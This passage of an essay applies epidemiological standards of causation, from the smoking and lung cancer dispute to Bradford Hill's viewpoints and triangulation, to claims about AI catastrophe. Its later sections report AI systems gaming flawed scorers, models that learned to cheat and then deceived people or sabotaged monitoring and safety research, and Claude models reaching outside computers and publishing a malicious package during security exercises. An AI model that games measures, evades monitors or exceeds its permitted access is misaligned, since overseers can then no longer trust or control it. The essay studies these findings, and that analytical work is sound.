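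He supported part of this with data on twins. Identical twins share their genes and fraternal twins share only some, so if genes affect smoking, identical twins should have more similar habits. Among German men, 12 of 51 identical pairs (24 per cent) had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 fraternal pairs (52 per cent). A critic suggested that identical twins might copy each other. Fisher answered with a second set of twins, mostly women. Habits differed in 4 of the 27 identical pairs separated around birth and in 5 of the 26 who were not, so copying did not seem to explain the resemblance.

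Fisher also pointed to an odd result in the 1950 study. Of the smokers with lung cancer, 61.6 per cent said they inhaled, compared with 67.2 per cent of the smokers without cancer. He wrote that anyone who believed smoking caused cancer should also believe that inhaling prevented it. Doll and Hill had already reported that the difference disappeared when they used a larger comparison group, and later studies mostly found that inhaling was associated with more cancer.

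His argument about people who gave up smoking was stronger. Their lower risk may not show that smoking causes lung cancer, because they chose to stop, and their genes might have influenced that choice as well. A controlled experiment would have settled the matter, but no one could ethically order thousands of people to smoke for 30 years.

### Why the trait would have to be so common

In 1959, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* with a simple algebraic argument that smokers' extra risk was too large for a hidden trait to explain.

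Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a trait does all the damage. Let *p* be the share of smokers who have the trait, *q* the share of non-smokers who have it, and *r* the number of times it multiplies a person's risk. If someone without the trait has a risk of 1, the average risk is 1 + *p*(*r* − 1) among smokers and 1 + *q*(*r* − 1) among non-smokers. Smokers' risk compared with non-smokers' is therefore:

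[1 + *p*(*r* − 1)] ÷ [1 + *q*(*r* − 1)]

Without the two 1s, this would equal *p* ÷ *q*, which measures how much commoner the trait is among smokers. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of a fraction greater than 1 always brings it closer to 1, so the ratio of risks must be smaller than *p* ÷ *q*. If smokers have nine times the risk, then, the trait must be more than nine times as common among them. The figures here are invented:

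| Smokers with the trait | Non-smokers with the trait | Trait multiplies risk by | Smokers' risk ÷ non-smokers' risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50 | 25.5 ÷ 13.25 = 1.9 |
| 90% | 10% | 50 | 45.1 ÷ 5.9 = 7.6 |
| 90% | 5% | 50 | 45.1 ÷ 3.45 = 13.1 |

Even a trait that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 50 explains less than a doubling of risk among smokers if it is only twice as common among them as among non-smokers. Heavy smokers' risk is even harder to explain this way, since Cornfield and colleagues put it at about 60 times that of non-smokers. For a trait to explain that whole difference, fewer than one non-smoker in 60 could have it, even if every heavy smoker did.

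Such a trait could still exist, but this shows what Fisher's supporters would have to find, and nobody could suggest a candidate. The twin data fell well short because they showed that genes influence smoking, but not that the same genes cause lung cancer. Fisher accepted that genes could not explain why lung cancer had become so much more common over the century. He thought smoking could not explain it either, because the disease had risen faster in men although women's smoking had grown more. But Doll and Hill had pointed out in 1950 that most women old enough to get the disease had never smoked or had only recently started.

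Zwahlen notes that Cornfield and colleagues could not refute every objection. They won the argument by showing that smoking explained the whole body of evidence much better than any rival explanation.

### The mechanism arrived 32 years late

The 1964 committee knew that cigarette smoke contained chemicals that cause cancer in animals, but the amounts seemed too small to account for the effect. The *Cancer* chapter of its report runs to more than 100 pages and has about one page on how tobacco tar might cause tumours.

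More than three decades later, Denissenko, Pao and colleagues (1996), in *Preferential Formation of Benzo[a]pyrene Adducts at Lung Cancer Mutational Hotspots in P53*, found what they called a direct link. They studied *P53*, a gene that helps to prevent tumours and is damaged in about 60 per cent of lung cancers. The damage tends to occur in a few places, especially positions 157, 248 and 273. Most scientists had assumed this was because changes there did the most to help a tumour grow.

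The body turns benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in cigarette smoke, into a substance that sticks to DNA. Denissenko and colleagues exposed human cells, including cells from the lining of the airways, to that substance. They then used enzymes that cut DNA near where the substance had stuck, and mapped the cuts along the gene. The substance attached especially strongly at positions 157, 248 and 273.

The match was imperfect. For example, tumours often have damage at position 179, where the substance hardly sticks, so another chemical in smoke probably causes that damage. But damage at position 157 is common only in lung cancer, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. *Tobacco smoke carcinogens, DNA damage and p53 mutations in smoking-associated cancers*, a later review, also attributes the mutations to direct damage by chemicals in smoke.

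None of this changed the conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer. Anyone who refused to believe it until scientists found the mechanism would have waited until 1996, 46 years after Doll and Hill's hospital study.

### An easier standard that needs victims

The smoking benchmark is easier to meet than the climate standard because it requires neither a known mechanism nor a model that can predict the future. If critics reject the AI warnings only because nobody can say exactly how a catastrophe would happen, they are asking for something the 1964 committee did not require.

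The smoking comparison helps the pessimists less than it may seem. In a recent dispute over whether repeated blows to the head cause a brain disease, some researchers argued that gaps in knowledge about smoking had not prevented a verdict, so similar gaps should not prevent one about head injuries. *Epidemiological Principles in Claims of Causality* calls this a straw man. The comparison works only if the rest of the evidence is as strong as it was for smoking. A missing mechanism was tolerable in 1964 because 36 studies all agreed and the difference in risk was tenfold.

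The AI pessimists have almost the reverse. They can describe in some detail how a powerful system might come to harm people, but they have no cases of the catastrophe they fear. Nobody can apply Korteweg's second condition, because there are no deaths for which to propose a rival cause.

This makes the smoking benchmark harder for an unbuilt technology to meet than the climate standard. Charney's group could warn about warming before it was visible, but Doll and Hill could not have started work until large numbers of people had fallen ill. By then, lung cancer was killing more than 9,000 people a year in England and Wales.

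### What a 1950-style study of AI could find

The benchmark suits harms from AI systems that people already use. Suppose psychiatrists suspect that long conversations with chatbots bring on psychotic episodes, in which people lose touch with reality. They could copy the 1950 design by interviewing 500 patients admitted with a first episode and 500 patients, matched to them by age and sex, who are in hospital for something else. The figures that follow are invented.

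Suppose 200 of the 500 psychiatric patients had been talking to a chatbot for more than two hours a day, compared with 50 of the 500 others. The odds of such use are 200 to 300 for the patients and 50 to 450 for the others, so the odds ratio is (200 ÷ 300) ÷ (50 ÷ 450) = 6.

The researchers would then face the same objections as Doll and Hill, and some would be harder to answer. A person who is becoming ill might turn to a chatbot for company, so the illness could be causing the conversations. Smoking usually began decades before the cancer, whereas here the gap might be a few weeks. Dated records of the conversations, used with the patients' permission, would help show which came first, and would be more reliable than the memories Doll and Hill had to depend on.

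Loneliness could be a hidden trait of the kind Fisher proposed. If 60 per cent of heavy users are lonely and 20 per cent of other people are, loneliness is three times as common among heavy users. By Cornfield's argument, loneliness alone can explain less than a threefold difference in risk, so it could not account for a sixfold one.

Next, researchers could follow a large group of healthy chatbot users for several years and see whether the risk rises with hours of use. Unlike tobacco researchers, they could also study what happens when a company changes its product for every user on the same day. If episodes then became rarer among its users but not among users of rival products, genes and loneliness would be poor explanations, because neither changes that quickly.

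The same approach could work for AI agents. Researchers could collect cases in which an agent deleted files or ignored an instruction to stop, and compare them with similar tasks that went well. They might find that one training method makes such failures several times as common. That would be evidence about how agents' aims go wrong and how often people catch the problem in time.

Proof that chatbots harm some vulnerable users, or that agents sometimes delete files, would still not show that a far more capable AI could cause a catastrophe, such as overpowering everyone. In the smoking research, evidence that smoking caused one disease did not establish that it caused another, so each disease needed its own cases. In 1964 the committee was sure about lung cancer, undecided about bladder cancer, and found no established relationship with stomach cancer. *Mortality from cancer in relation to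 smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005), which looked back over 50 years of the doctors' study, reported 638 deaths from a group of other cancers that, taken together, were clearly unrelated to smoking.

Researchers could measure whether failures become more serious as systems become more capable, and try to extend that trend. But Doll and Hill estimated the risk of 60 cigarettes a day from people who smoked about that many, while a forecast about superhuman AI would have to extrapolate well beyond any system in the data. Extinction also couldn't be studied the same way, because there would be no survivors to interview and no unaffected group for comparison.

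## Applying Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints to a claim about AI

In January 1965, Hill gave a lecture to the Royal Society of Medicine, *The Environment and Disease*, about how a doctor who suspected that a dust or an oil in one factory was making workers ill might decide whether the suspicion was right. Such a doctor rarely had as much evidence as the 1964 committee on smoking, which could draw on 36 studies of a habit that millions of people shared.

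He started from an association already too clear to be chance, such as extra lung disease among workers who breathe a certain dust. Before concluding that the dust was the cause, he would consider the association from nine "viewpoints":

- *Strength:* how much more common the illness is among exposed people. Chimney sweeps once died of scrotal cancer at about 200 times the rate of workers who did not handle tar or mineral oils.
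- *Consistency:* whether different people have found the association in different places. Hill gave most weight to similar results from different methods, since repeating a flawed method repeats the flaw.
- *Specificity:* whether the harm is limited to particular workers and particular diseases.
- *Temporality:* whether the exposure came before the illness. People who already have tuberculosis might choose a certain kind of work.
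- *Biological gradient*, or dose-response: whether more exposure brings more illness.
- *Plausibility:* whether current knowledge offers a way for the cause to produce the illness.
- *Coherence:* whether a causal explanation fits the other known facts about the disease.
- *Experiment:* whether the illness becomes rarer when somebody removes the suspected cause.
- *Analogy:* whether something similar has caused similar harm. After thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, Hill would have accepted slighter evidence against another drug taken in pregnancy.

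Hill refused to turn his nine viewpoints into rules. He said none of them could be required as a "sine qua non", or indispensable condition. He made no exception for temporality, though later writers often do, because a cause cannot come after its effect. Columbia University's *Problems with using criteria for casual inference*, a teaching page adapted from a textbook by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, notes that people regard temporality as "the only true causal criterion".

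His example of the nickel refiners of South Wales shows why he wanted no rules. In ten years, 16 of about 1,000 workers and pensioners died of lung cancer, compared with one expected at national rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nose, compared with a fraction of one. Hill knew of no parallel study, nobody had identified the chemical responsible, and animal experiments had offered no support until shortly before he spoke. But the extra cancers occurred only among men in the chemical processes, and no man who joined after the refinery's 1923 changes developed cancer of the nose. Hill doubted anyone would hesitate to call this proof of a grave hazard. He thought the fundamental question was whether any other explanation was as likely as cause and effect.

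Hill also said that, on scientific grounds, the consequences of a verdict on causation should not influence the verdict, but that in practice people need more evidence for some actions than for others. Relatively slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because a mistake would do little harm. Fair evidence might justify replacing a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace. Only very strong evidence would justify making people burn a fuel they dislike, or give up cigarettes, fats and sugar.

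### Why nobody should add up the marks

Savitz, Pearce and Rothman (2025), in *Hill's Considerations Are Not Causal Criteria*, complain that people still misuse Hill's nine viewpoints by giving a mark for each, and argue that no algorithm can establish causation.

The nickel refinery would score lower on consistency and plausibility, although the hazard was real. But carrying a cigarette lighter would score well as a cause of lung cancer. People who carry lighters get the disease more often, and repeated studies would confirm this. They also start carrying lighters decades before the cancer appears, and those who use them most have the highest risk. A researcher would discover the mistake only by considering smoking as a rival explanation and testing it. Savitz and colleagues prefer methods that directly estimate how much of a result a rival explanation could produce, as Cornfield and colleagues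 did with Fisher's hidden trait.

A single viewpoint can also mislead. According to Columbia University's page, a harm that appears only above a threshold will not show a steady gradient. This matters for AI because many pessimists expect serious trouble only above some level of capability.

A more recent reworking, *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, relates Hill's viewpoints to newer approaches that define a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Doctors can never observe both outcomes for the same smoker, but AI researchers come much closer because they can train two copies of the same model and change only how they reward it.

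### Experiments on gaming a measure

Two claims from the argument about AI can illustrate what the viewpoints are useful for, though the viewpoints are not an established method of grading such claims. Claim A is that rewarding AI systems on an imperfect measure makes them game the measure. Claim B is that more capable systems trained this way will cause a catastrophe.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey by Rogero (2026) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a harmless example of claim A. OpenAI used an automatic scorer to train its model to have a "nerdy" personality. The scorer happened to give higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT began to mention them often.

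Usually nobody can measure exactly how good an answer is, so a rising score may mean either improvement or gaming. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by choosing a task that a computer can mark perfectly. They used sets of rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions according to ten facts, such as the tool requested and the user's role. A small language model had to explain each decision by citing the facts that mattered. The ten facts could combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program could work out exactly which ones mattered.

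The researchers trained copies of the same model with different scorers. With the perfect scorer, the model's true score on unfamiliar rules rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. One flawed scorer checked whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its answers, and in one case cited eight facts when only three mattered. At the end of one run, the model scored 0.940 on the flawed scorer, but its true score had fallen to 0.667. The true score in a second run ended at 0.639. The average of the two was 0.653, which is 0.218 lower than with the perfect scorer.

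Other flaws had different effects. When the scorer's copy of the rules lacked one rule, the model still reached 0.875 in one run and 0.840 in another, about as good as with the perfect scorer. Random mistakes did more damage as they became more common:

| Chance that the scorer misreads whether an answer cites a given fact | True score after training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.871 (two runs) |
| 5% | 0.821 (one run) |
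| 15% | 0.663 (two runs) |
| 30% | 0.641 (one run) |

A scorer with a 15 per cent error rate per fact makes at least one mistake in about 80 per cent of ten-fact answers (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The table shows a dose-response relationship for spoiled training, not for gaming, because these models did not pad their answers. Claim A is therefore too broad. Gaming appeared when the scorer overrated something the model could easily learn to do.

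Arunkumar and colleagues then repeated the experiment with different software, two models and several settings. The scorer that ignored irrelevant facts lowered the true score in all ten runs, and clearly in seven. But the loss was 0.017 to 0.096, less than half the original 0.218, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a better example of dose-response in gaming. The researchers trained a model to answer medical and science questions while another AI system marked each answer against a list of required points. Some runs used a weak marker and others a strong one. A panel of three leading AI models that were not used in training checked the marking. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the points the marker had just begun to award were rejected by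 all three panel models.

| Marker | Subject | Undeserved share of newly awarded points |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Of every 100 points that the weak medical marker newly awarded, 39 were undeserved early in training and 65 at the end. If training time is the dose, this is the kind of gradient Hill looked for. Two larger models showed the same pattern in medicine. The comparison between markers also suggests a gradient, although two markers are too few to draw a curve. The panel could also be wrong, but its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with one another.

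The strong marker did not solve the whole problem. Judges who used the list of required points preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without the list preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the lists did not penalise the loss of accuracy and concision enough.

The harm can also take time to appear. On a separate medical test, the model with the weak marker improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A researcher who stopped at step 200 would have decided that the weak marker was good enough. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect this pattern. It proves that, under general conditions, pushing harder on a flawed measure either helps throughout, harms throughout, or switches once between the two.

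Telling a system not to cheat helps only a little. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models and found that instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not end it, and that most models cheated more as tasks became harder. Rogero reproduces 2025 results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which cheating occurred in 80 per cent of attempts with the original instructions, 70 per cent with a request not to "reward hack", and 95 per cent with a request to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended.

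### Whether gaming spreads to other behaviour

Cheating on tests is mostly a nuisance if it stops there, but Claim B becomes more credible if a system that has learned to cheat on tests also starts to misbehave elsewhere.

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported this result in November 2025. They told models about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in the instructions or through invented documents, then trained them on programming tasks where the cheats worked. They then gave the models unrelated tests. According to Rogero's summary, learning to cheat made the models far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

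Outsiders could not check this directly because they lacked access to Claude and to Anthropic's training methods. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four freely available models. They also trained versions the same way with the cheats disabled, to separate the effect of cheating from the effect of training.

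When the instructions described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most runs. When the models knew about the cheats only from about 70,000 invented documents, two of the four learned to cheat. The larger of these misbehaved significantly more on the unrelated tests than its version without cheats. The smaller one misbehaved even more often, but its version without cheats had also become slightly worse, so the effect of cheating was less clear.

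Much of the increase came from one test. In the worst of these runs, the average rate of misbehaviour across six tests was 12.8 per cent. The rate on one test, Frame Colleague, was 65 per cent, which contributed 65 ÷ 6 = 10.8 points of that average. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the instructions, the largest model misbehaved significantly less than before. They concluded that their models consistently learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour followed only inconsistently.

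They also found that the invented documents made two of the models misbehave more, even before any training on the programming tasks. Anthropic had not seen this effect. Without the cheat-free versions for comparison, the researchers might have attributed the change to cheating instead of to the documents about it.

Qi, Wright and colleagues provide evidence about timing in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. Their starting model never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks before it learned to game its rewards, and they call reward hacking "a pretty plausible culprit" for such attacks. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the UK group's design because other things can also change during training.

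### The comparison with ape-language research

Some critics think much research on dangerous AI behaviour is poor science. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that people do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words as people do. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking repeatedly for an orange. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

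Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the research on scheming. They say it relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks comparison groups, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and too readily attributes beliefs and intentions to machines. In one case, a researcher suggested the website TaskRabbit to GPT-4 and used it on the model's behalf, but the famous version of the story is that GPT-4 hired a worker there and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out machines. In another study, researchers instructed models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, then treated the wrong answers as a warning that models might hide their abilities. That study fails Hill's fundamental question because obedience explains the answers equally well.

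Defenders of the research accept that claims about how a system tends to behave need a comparison group. They reply that a single example can disprove a company's assurance that its model never does something, and that many safety tests are designed to find such examples. They also defend words such as "deceive", because nobody can define deception without referring to what the deceiver believes.

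Another reply is that AI improves so quickly that a study with every possible control might appear too late to be useful. Summerfield and colleagues admit that AI differs from apes in this respect, but think that researchers have sacrificed too much rigour for speed. They deny that a possible catastrophe justifies accepting weaker evidence of scheming. Hill likewise judged whether the evidence showed causation without regard to the consequences.

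The criticism weakens claim A only slightly. Summerfield and colleagues themselves say that trained systems are prone to misbehave when designers specify their rewards badly, and the later experiments on scorers and markers have comparison groups and measured results. The criticism applies more strongly to the finding that cheating spreads, because that finding depends partly on invented scenarios.

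### The two claims compared

The table describes the evidence for both claims instead of giving marks.

| Viewpoint | Claim A: flawed measures cause gaming | Claim B: more capable systems trained this way will cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Sometimes large, but the size varies a great deal | Empty |
| Consistency | Found by several groups in many models, though some flaws do no harm | Empty |
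| Specificity | Good: scorers that ignored irrelevant facts produced padding, and other flaws did not | Empty |
| Temporality | Good: gaming grows after training on the flawed measure begins | Empty |
| Gradient | Fair: undeserved points increase with training under a weak marker | Empty |
| Plausibility | Strong: training reinforces whatever scores well | Argument only |
| Coherence | Good: other kinds of training produce similar failures | Mostly argument |
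| Experiment | Strong: researchers change the scorer and the gaming changes | Empty |
| Analogy | Good: schools teach to the test | Argument only |

Claim A does best on experiment, which Hill thought could provide the strongest support. He had to wait for a factory to change its oil or for smokers to quit, while AI researchers can choose which copy of a model gets the flawed scorer.

The claim also has a plausible mechanism. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, proposes that a measure compresses a complicated aim into a simpler signal, and that a powerful system then finds the places where the two differ. The survey calls gaming an "inevitable consequence", but that is too strong, because some of the flawed scorers did no harm. The idea also fits failures outside reward-based training. Rogero cites a program that learned to spot pneumonia partly by recognising scans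 from hospitals where the disease was common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

Claim B has six empty entries because Hill's method starts with an observed association, and no such catastrophe has happened. Researchers could not run an experiment by removing the suspected cause either. If developers adopted a safeguard and no catastrophe followed, nobody would know whether the safeguard had prevented one.

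Researchers can look for a gradient in smaller failures, but the results are mixed. Rogero lists three comparisons. More capable models generally cheated more in two of them, although each had an exception for one company's models, and cheated less in the third. In one of the repeated experiments with flawed scorers, a model that had barely been affected by the scorer's flaw began to exploit it after better initial training. That supports the worry that skill makes gaming worse, but it is a single result from a very small model.

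The evidence from real incidents is similarly mixed. Anthropic investigated four cases in 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security exercises. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but the connection was open by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. When Anthropic simulated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

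These incidents caused real harm, so they were not just laboratory artefacts, but they are poor evidence for claim B. Anthropic found that the models had pursued only the exercises it had set them and had not tried to hide their actions. It could not trace the models' biased reasoning to a single root cause in training. Anthropic was judging its own products, but it has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

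### The entries that argument can fill

Supporters of claim B can offer evidence of only plausibility, coherence and analogy before a catastrophe happens. Hill never formally ranked his nine viewpoints, but he listed strength first and explained why these three had limits.

Hill was convinced that nobody could demand plausibility, because it depends on the knowledge of the day. He recalled a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous for a passenger on an emigrant ship to blame vermin for his typhus. Lice do spread typhus, but the explanation seemed absurd because biologists did not yet know enough. Ignorance can also make a false explanation seem reasonable. When nobody knows how a far more capable AI would behave, most stories about it fit the established facts, including stories in which people easily keep control.

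Coherence requires only that an explanation not seriously conflict with known facts. Claim B fits the experiments on gaming, but so does the rival claim that developers will notice gaming and correct it before it becomes dangerous. Hill thought laboratory findings could greatly strengthen a case, citing John Snow, who linked cholera to polluted water some thirty years before Robert Koch identified the bacterium. But Snow had already compared death rates, recording 71 deaths per 10,000 houses that received sewage-polluted water and 5 per 10,000 that received cleaner water. Claim B has no comparable data for laboratory findings to strengthen.

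Hill thought analogy could reduce the amount of evidence needed but could not replace it. Even after thalidomide, he wanted some evidence about a new drug. Pessimists cite human species that were replaced, and sceptics cite harmless inventions, but neither analogy provides any observations of advanced AI.

Researchers can therefore use Hill's viewpoints to grade several links in the argument for catastrophe. They can test whether a training method causes gaming, whether the gaming spreads, and whether people would catch it. Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably detected behaviour like that in the incidents, but that another kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led that monitor to classify the targets as simulated. Researchers cannot grade the last link, from a failure of control to a catastrophe, in this way because they have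 nothing to count.

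## Combining different kinds of evidence when the mechanism is unknown

Hill gave more weight to agreement between different methods than to repeated results from the same one, and epidemiologists have since developed this preference into a procedure called triangulation. Triangulation matters to the AI dispute because the pessimists have several kinds of evidence, each weak. If the possible sources of error in each kind were unrelated, their agreement would count for a good deal, even though nobody has observed an AI catastrophe or can say exactly how one would happen.

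### Breastfeeding, body weight and pigeons

*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines triangulation as combining several approaches to a causal question when each has different and largely unrelated main biases. The approaches must address the same question. Researchers must also name the main biases of each approach and, where they can, say whether these would make the effect look larger or smaller. Triangulation works best when some of the biases run in opposite directions, because they would then make the results differ.

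Combining different kinds of evidence differs from repeating the same kind of study. A meta-analysis combines studies of similar design to get a more precise answer, on the assumption that none of them is biased. If they all have the same bias, the combined answer will be more precise but still wrong.

For example, does breastfeeding make children thinner in later life? A review of studies with up to 355,301 participants found that breastfed people had a lower average body mass index (weight adjusted for height). But most of the studies did not allow for the mother's own weight or social class, and in countries such as Britain better-off women breastfeed more. Adding another 355,000 people from similar studies would not remove that bias. Lawlor and colleagues compared the result with evidence of other kinds:

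- *Poorer countries.* Among 4,852 British children, longer breastfeeding went with a lower body mass index. Among 10,912 people in five low- and middle-income countries, where better-off women did not breastfeed more, it did not.
- *A randomised trial.* Researchers in Belarus assigned 17,046 mothers at random to a programme promoting breastfeeding or to ordinary care. The programme greatly increased breastfeeding but made no difference to the children's body mass index at six and a half or eleven and a half. If it had also encouraged healthier habits in general, that would have made breastfeeding look more beneficial, so this bias cannot explain the result.
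- *Pigeons and mice.* Breastfed British children were less likely to be obese at seven. They were also less likely, to the same degree, to live in a home that pigeons had got into, and more likely to live in one with mice. Breastfeeding does not keep pigeons out, so differences between families probably explain the pattern.

A comparison of siblings was too small to help. The other methods all indicated that breastfeeding has no meaningful effect on later body mass index, although the largest body of research had suggested an effect.

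According to *Infant Nutrition and Later Health*, a 2005 meta-analysis linked breastfeeding to systolic blood pressure 1.4 millimetres of mercury lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.6 to 2.2. The Belarus trial found no difference. The meta-analysis's narrow interval made chance an unlikely explanation for its result, but it could not rule out a bias shared by the studies it combined.

Running several statistical analyses on one data set is not triangulation, because the same measurement errors and missing facts affect them all.

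### What a shared assumption costs

Methods that look different can share a bias. To find out whether LDL, a type of cholesterol, causes heart disease, researchers could use a trial of statins, which are drugs that lower LDL, or study people who inherited gene variants that lower it. But some of those variants act on the same chemical pathway as statins. If statins also change other fats in the blood that affect the heart, the variants probably do too, and both studies will give the same wrong answer. Lawlor and colleagues would therefore not count these as two separate approaches.

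To see how much this matters, suppose, with invented figures, that a line of evidence depends on an assumption with a 30 per cent chance of being faulty. If the assumption is sound, the evidence comes out positive 80 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 20 per cent when it is false. If the assumption is faulty, the evidence comes out positive 80 per cent of the time whether or not the claim is true.

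The chance of a positive result is therefore 0.8 if the claim is true and (0.7 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.38 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.1.

Three positive lines with separate assumptions multiply, giving 2.105³ = 9.3. If all three depend on the same assumption, they are sound or faulty together:

- If the claim is true, the chance that all three are positive is 0.8³ = 0.512.
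- If it is false, the chance is (0.7 × 0.2³) + (0.3 × 0.8³) = 0.159.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.512 ÷ 0.159 = 3.2.

The table shows what happens to someone who starts with a 10 per cent belief in the claim.

| Positive lines | Ratio, separate assumptions | Belief | Ratio, one shared assumption | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 19% | 2.1 | 19% |
| 2 | 4.4 | 33% | 2.9 | 24% |
| 3 | 9.3 | 51% | 3.2 | 26% |
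| 10 | about 1,700 | 99.5% | 3.3 | 27% |

The ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.3, however many lines of evidence share the assumption, because there is always a 30 per cent chance that a fault in it explains all the positive results. Checking the assumption is therefore more useful than adding lines. If researchers cut the chance of a fault to 10 per cent, the same three positive results would give a ratio of 8.8.

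Two positive results that rely on the same assumption are also stronger evidence if a fault in that assumption would bias them in opposite directions. Suppose the fault would make one line of evidence positive 80 per cent of the time and the other only 20 per cent. Two positive results then give a likelihood ratio of [(0.7 × 0.64) + (0.3 × 0.16)] ÷ [(0.7 × 0.04) + (0.3 × 0.16)] = 6.5, compared with 2.9 if the fault would make both positive 80 per cent of the time.

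### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that, to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally have to show both that the effect varies with the cause after allowing for other explanations and that some mechanism connects the two. They need not know the mechanism's details. Russo and Williamson argued that an association can come from chance, bias or a hidden trait, and that evidence of a mechanism helps to exclude these.

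Research on mobile phones and cancer illustrates the appeal of the Russo–Williamson thesis. Two large studies linked the heaviest phone use to certain cancers, but the evidence for a mechanism was weak, and expert reviewers neither established nor ruled out a causal link.

Smoking is the best-known counterexample, since scientists accepted that it causes lung cancer decades before they found the mechanism. Defenders of the thesis can reply that the studies of smokers were themselves evidence that some mechanism existed.

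*Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), by the philosopher Alex Broadbent, gives an older case. In nineteenth-century Vienna, Ignaz Semmelweis argued that medical students with dirty hands were giving mothers childbed fever. Disinfecting hands reduced the deaths, but many doctors rejected his conclusion because he had no plausible account of how the disease spread, and more women died as a result. The mechanism he proposed, involving decaying animal matter in the blood, was wrong. Broadbent argues that if the thesis is a rule about what people ought to believe, then without germ theory we would still be right to dismiss Semmelweis, however well disinfection worked.

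Broadbent has two further objections to requiring a known mechanism. Turks knew for centuries that adding water turns the spirit raki cloudy, without knowing why. And every mechanism consists of smaller causal steps, so a strict rule would require a mechanism for each of those too. He concludes that discovering the mechanism is "a good goal, but a lousy method".

Others defend weaker versions of the thesis. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, finds the thesis ambiguous and supports two of these but not the stronger versions. Donald Gillies requires only a plausible mechanism, meaning one that background knowledge supports even if no experiment has tested it. This excludes a story that is merely persuasive, which partly answers the worry that people can nearly always think of a plausible mechanism.

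None of these positions helps the AI pessimists much. The philosophers mostly disagree about whether an observed difference is enough without a mechanism, and the pessimists have no observed difference to cite. Broadbent also distinguishes showing how a cause could produce an effect from showing how it actually does. Only the second proves the causal claim, and experiments on present AI systems can at most show how a catastrophe could happen.

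Scientists can start with a mechanism or with an observed effect. Physicists knew how carbon dioxide traps heat before the warming was clear, while doctors knew that smokers got more lung cancer before anyone knew how smoking caused it. In both cases, the evidence that came later could have counted against the claim. The planet might not have warmed, or the chemicals in smoke might have damaged DNA in places where tumours show no damage. The AI warnings start with a mechanism, as climate science did, but theirs is much less certain, and the effect still to be observed would be the catastrophe itself.

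### How a cancer agency combines evidence

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has rules for cases in which studies of people are inconclusive. Its working groups separately rate the evidence from people, laboratory animals and mechanisms. IARC (2019) calls human evidence "sufficient" if scientists have ruled out chance, bias and confounding (hidden traits like Fisher's) with reasonable confidence. It is "limited" if a causal link is credible but they cannot rule these out, and "inadequate" if studies are missing, poor or inconsistent. The main combinations are these:

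| Human evidence | Animal evidence | Mechanistic evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Not needed | Not needed | Carcinogenic |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | Carcinogenic |
| Limited | Sufficient | Anything weaker | Probably carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells | Probably carcinogenic |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Possibly carcinogenic |
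| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | Possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Not classifiable |

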